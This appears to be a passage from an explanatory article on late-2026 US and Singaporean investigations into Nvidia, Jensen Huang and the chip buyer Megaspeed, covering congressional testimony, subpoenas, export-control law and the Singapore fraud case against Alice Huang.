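Huang said he did not know Kang Wei, the financier who insiders say really ran Megaspeed. This was one of his firmer answers, and it may matter more. The Wall Street Journal had reported in November that the two men had known each other for more than a decade. The newspaper's sources may be wrong, or Huang may have met Kang without feeling that he knew him. Investigators could check his answer against calendars and messages that reporters can't demand.

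Huang could not recall whether his security clearance was still active, what level it was, or whether he had told the government about his affairs. People with clearances generally have to report close, continuing relationships with foreign citizens. The government keeps the file, so an official could quickly check whether he did.

When Moolenaar and Mast published the transcript on 4 December, they accused Huang of "willful blindness" to his role in national security, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). They probably meant it as a political criticism, but willful blindness also matters under US export regulations. A company "knows" that a customer will divert chips if it is aware of a high probability that the customer will, and investigators can infer such awareness if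 the company deliberately avoided the facts. Huang's defence that Nvidia never sold restricted chips to anyone it believed was diverting them would therefore fail if Nvidia had deliberately avoided finding out.

### What Nvidia's general counsel said

Teter testified on 2 December. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026) sets out this account of events in 2025:

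1. Jensen Huang and two senior Nvidia executives met Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer to discuss Singapore's investigation of her.
2. Teter learned of the meeting from an email and understood that the executives wanted him to "find out what's going on".
3. Probably within days, he spoke to Alice Huang and a lawyer for Megaspeed.
4. He then told Kessler that Nvidia had a "strange issue", and Kessler directed him to the enforcement officials responsible.
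5. Those officials told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an ongoing investigation.

Although a company has good reason to ask about an investigation into its customer, it is unusual for its chief executive to meet the person under investigation and for its top lawyer then to approach the government. Asked whether Jensen Huang had wanted this as a favour to Alice Huang, Teter said one "must consider the possibility".

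Teter was guessing at someone else's motives, and he may not be a neutral witness. He has "personal feelings" about the reinstatement and believes Huang withheld information from him. Huang had also spent much of the previous day telling the committees that export compliance and customer checks were Teter's responsibility. Each man has an interest in blaming the other, so the emails will be better evidence than either man's account.

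The committee gave more prominence to another of Teter's answers. He said that around early 2026 Kessler sent him draft security conditions for selling H200 chips to China. Teter passed them to Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, collected their edits and, at Kessler's request, presented the companies' position on a call with several US agencies. The committee's summary describes this as Chinese military companies helping to write American rules. Officials often ask an industry whether a proposed rule is workable, though, and the summary doesn't mention whether Kessler accepted any of the edits. Still, Alibaba's subsidiary Apex was the main customer of Megaspeed, which the Commerce Department had been investigating since 2024.

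### The Senate and the commerce secretary

Huang testified in public on 3 December to the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. He disclosed that Trump had called him twice during his absence from Nvidia, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, had asked which officials gave the "input" that the directors relied on when they rehired him. Huang identified Vance as the person who arranged it but did not name the officials who gave it.

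Mollman and Feldman also report that Huang told Pete Ricketts, a Republican from Nebraska, that he had not volunteered anything about his affairs to Nvidia or its directors, and that the directors had not asked him directly until recently. Ricketts replied that he did not believe a word of it and called for the committee to subpoena the directors. The directors are best placed to say what Huang told them before they expressed confidence in him on 8 November, and what had satisfied them by 23 November. So far, the only public accounts come from unnamed sources and the company's carefully worded announcements.

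Huang also promoted Fleet Intelligence, an Nvidia system that helps verify a chip's identity and location after its sale. He conceded that some customers and countries might not accept it. The House chairmen want Congress to require location checks through the Chip Security Act, one of four export bills they hope to attach to the annual defence bill.

Senators of both parties are now at least as interested in Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Mollman (2026) says in *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* that they want to know why his department took so long to blacklist Megaspeed and whether Nvidia influenced the investigators. Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, said on 6 December that something had gone "badly wrong" at the department. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already complained about the delay.

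Lutnick was due to testify but backed out on 1 December. Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's Republican chairman, called this "troubling and potentially telling". Inquisitr's *Tim Scott calls Lutnick's refusal to testify 'troubling and potentially telling'* (2026) explains that Scott needed either Warren's agreement or a committee vote to issue a subpoena. The White House said the next day that Lutnick would testify after all. Lotz and Pantazi (2026) reported in *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* that the committee authorised a subpoena anyway, in case he fails to appear on 17 December.

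### What Democrats plan for January

Democrats take control of both chambers in January, when Warren will become chair of the Banking Committee. Robert Garcia, who will chair House Oversight, says no president with money in a company should take part in its board's decisions. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and Lutnick's department.

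House subpoenas lapse when a Congress ends, so House committees will have to demand again anything they have not received by early January. Senate subpoenas do not lapse this way. The new Democratic chairs will probably repeat many of the demands, but Republican chairmen have asked mainly about Huang and Megaspeed, while Democrats ask at least as much about Trump.

Garcia and three other senior House Democrats wrote to Trump on 24 November. *House Democrats Demand Answers from Trump on NVIDIA* (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, 2026) lists their main questions: when Trump first heard that Huang was in a relationship with a suspected Chinese agent, who told him and what he did about it. They also asked whether anyone was investigating Huang's lobbying. Trump at first denied that anyone had told him about the risks in May, then said they "could have been mentioned". He had taken Huang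 to China on Air Force One despite the reported warning.

They demanded all communications between the administration and Nvidia's directors from 12 to 23 November. Trump could ignore them in November because a minority can't issue subpoenas. From January he could still claim executive privilege, which protects confidential advice to a president, but that claim is much weaker for conversations with outsiders. Nvidia's directors also have their own emails, notes and phone records, so subpoenaing Nvidia may be the quickest way to find out what Trump told the board.

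### The Commerce and Justice departments

On 16 November the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that Megaspeed was under investigation. American agencies rarely discuss open investigations, but the departments said they wanted to correct inaccurate reports. Commerce opened the case in 2024 after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June they inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

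The Commerce Department can fine a company for breaking the export rules even if it did not mean to. To win a conviction, Justice Department prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that someone broke the rules wilfully, and the maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. Prosecutors can obtain bank records, search warrants and testimony from insiders who want a lighter sentence. With serial numbers from Nvidia, they might be able to trace where particular machines went, which the records leaked to the press don't show.

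EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reported that Commerce had paused its inquiry at the Justice Department's request. The joint statement does not mention a pause, but one would be normal because prosecutors don't want a parallel inquiry to reveal their evidence or alert witnesses.

A more troubling report remains unconfirmed. According to YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026), after Nvidia's lawyer called Kessler, someone told the Commerce investigators to clear any contact with Nvidia through him. Commerce has not said who gave the order. Teter's testimony confirms that he contacted Kessler, but not that Kessler or anyone else restricted the investigators. Such a rule could be meant to protect a company or to stop its lawyers from pestering investigators, and Kessler's emails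 should show which.

It is also unclear when Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. The departments say that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but Teter testified that he ordered the block in October. Both could be right if compliance staff acted first and Teter later widened the ban. If only the October date is right, Nvidia was still willing to sell to Megaspeed for four months after American agents inspected it. Teter also indicated that Nvidia may not have told its server makers about the block, which would help explain how Megaspeed went on importing Nvidia's chips.

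The government did not blacklist Megaspeed until 23 November 2026, about two years after Commerce opened its case. To blacklist a company, officials need only specific facts that give them reasonable cause to see a threat to national security or foreign policy, not proof of a crime. A wish to keep the investigation secret might explain the first part of the delay, but it can't explain much after June 2025, when American agents interviewed Alice Huang in person. Prosecutors may have had other reasons to ask for more time, and Lutnick will presumably give some on 17 December.

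By 2 December Nvidia had received federal subpoenas as a witness in criminal smuggling cases rather than as their focus, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026). On 3 December a Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

### Counterintelligence and securities

No agency has publicly confirmed a counterintelligence investigation of either Huang. The reports of surveillance come from unnamed officials, but the agencies' classified briefing to Congress in November shows that they had collected intelligence on Alice Huang. Counterintelligence work aims to find out what a foreign service wants and to stop it, and it often ends without charges. The agencies could establish whether the Ministry of State Security recruited her, which no company lawyer or reporter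 can do, but the agencies may never publish the answer. The congressional intelligence committees can read the underlying material and could press the agencies to declassify part of it.

The SEC, the markets regulator, does not seem to have confirmed an investigation either, but it rarely does so early on. Nvidia has admitted that senior managers failed to report relationships, which gives the SEC an obvious reason to ask questions. The SEC can also compel testimony from people who refuse to speak to the board's lawyers.

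### What the president's clearance can change

Trump announced on 23 November that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. The announcement is not a pardon and has no legal force, so prosecutors under this administration or the next could still charge him if they found evidence. Most federal crimes must be charged within five years. Megaspeed's big shipments began in June 2024, so charges over even the earliest of them would still be possible for a few months after Trump leaves office in January 2029. Any false statement to Congress in December 2026 could be charged until December 2031.

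The clearance may have a large effect on the investigations even if nobody orders an investigator to stop. The Justice Department, the FBI and Commerce all answer to the president, who also appoints the SEC's members. To find out how Megaspeed got its chips, prosecutors have to ask what Nvidia's executives knew about the customer. An official who pursues that question now risks showing that the president and the attorney general spoke too soon.

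It might also help Megaspeed. If its executives ever stand trial, their lawyers could argue that Nvidia knew who the chips were for and that the government saw nothing wrong with Nvidia's conduct. That would make it harder for prosecutors to prove that the defendants knew they were breaking the law.

Congress can continue investigating without the president's permission, but it depends on his Justice Department to prosecute witnesses who defy its subpoenas. A committee can instead ask a court to enforce a subpoena, but this can take months or years.

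### Singapore

Singapore's police and customs began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, in February 2025. The Ministry of Home Affairs says they did so on their own initiative and did not investigate Alice Huang for espionage. The suspected offences are false declarations in connection with buying servers.

Between February 2025 and July 2026, Singapore charged four people and four companies with offences that include fraud by false representation in the purchase of servers, which carries up to 20 years in prison. Singapore does not enforce foreign export controls, so prosecutors in a fraud case like this have to show that the buyer knowingly made a false statement, for example about where the servers would end up. US export controls would give the buyer a reason to lie, but prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone violated them.

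This makes the seller an important witness, because it knows what the buyer told it. Singapore's police wanted information from the American server maker Supermicro, which gave "limited cooperation". They asked US officials for help at a meeting in July 2025 and have repeated the request several times since that September, with little result. Koh (2026), in *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police*, cites the shortage of foreign help as a reason the authorities lacked evidence against her.

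That explanation is only partly convincing. Megaspeed placed most of its known orders with a different server maker, Aivres, and the police were also investigating other companies, so the Supermicro records may have mattered more to those cases. The seller's staff may also have known the truth, and fraud is harder to prove if the supposed victim was part of the scheme. In a separate case, American prosecutors have charged a Supermicro co-founder with helping to divert servers.

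Police interviewed Alice Huang on 24 June 2025, the day of the American inspection, and impounded her passport because she did not live in Singapore. The ministry mentions no arrest and no seizure of servers or money. In February 2026 the police concluded that they could not prove she had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a "stern warning" for misleading them about her role, and barred her from returning. Singapore's authorities give stern warnings, which are not convictions, when they believe someone committed an offence but decide not to prosecute.

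She got her passport back on 26 February and left the same day, about eight months after the American criminal investigation of her company began. No public evidence suggests that the United States asked Singapore to keep her there. Such a request might have failed, since extradition usually requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. By May she was in Beijing, where, Teter testified, she asked a group of Nvidia employees for a job in government affairs. She did not get the job. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so American prosecutors may have lost their best chance to question her again.

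Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six people, none of whom has been in the country since the investigation began. Singapore could have trouble bringing them to court, but Megaspeed is a Singapore company, so the police can demand its records and question its accountants there. Those records could help show who really controlled Megaspeed and from where, which would help the Commerce Department decide whether the shipments to Malaysia needed an American licence.
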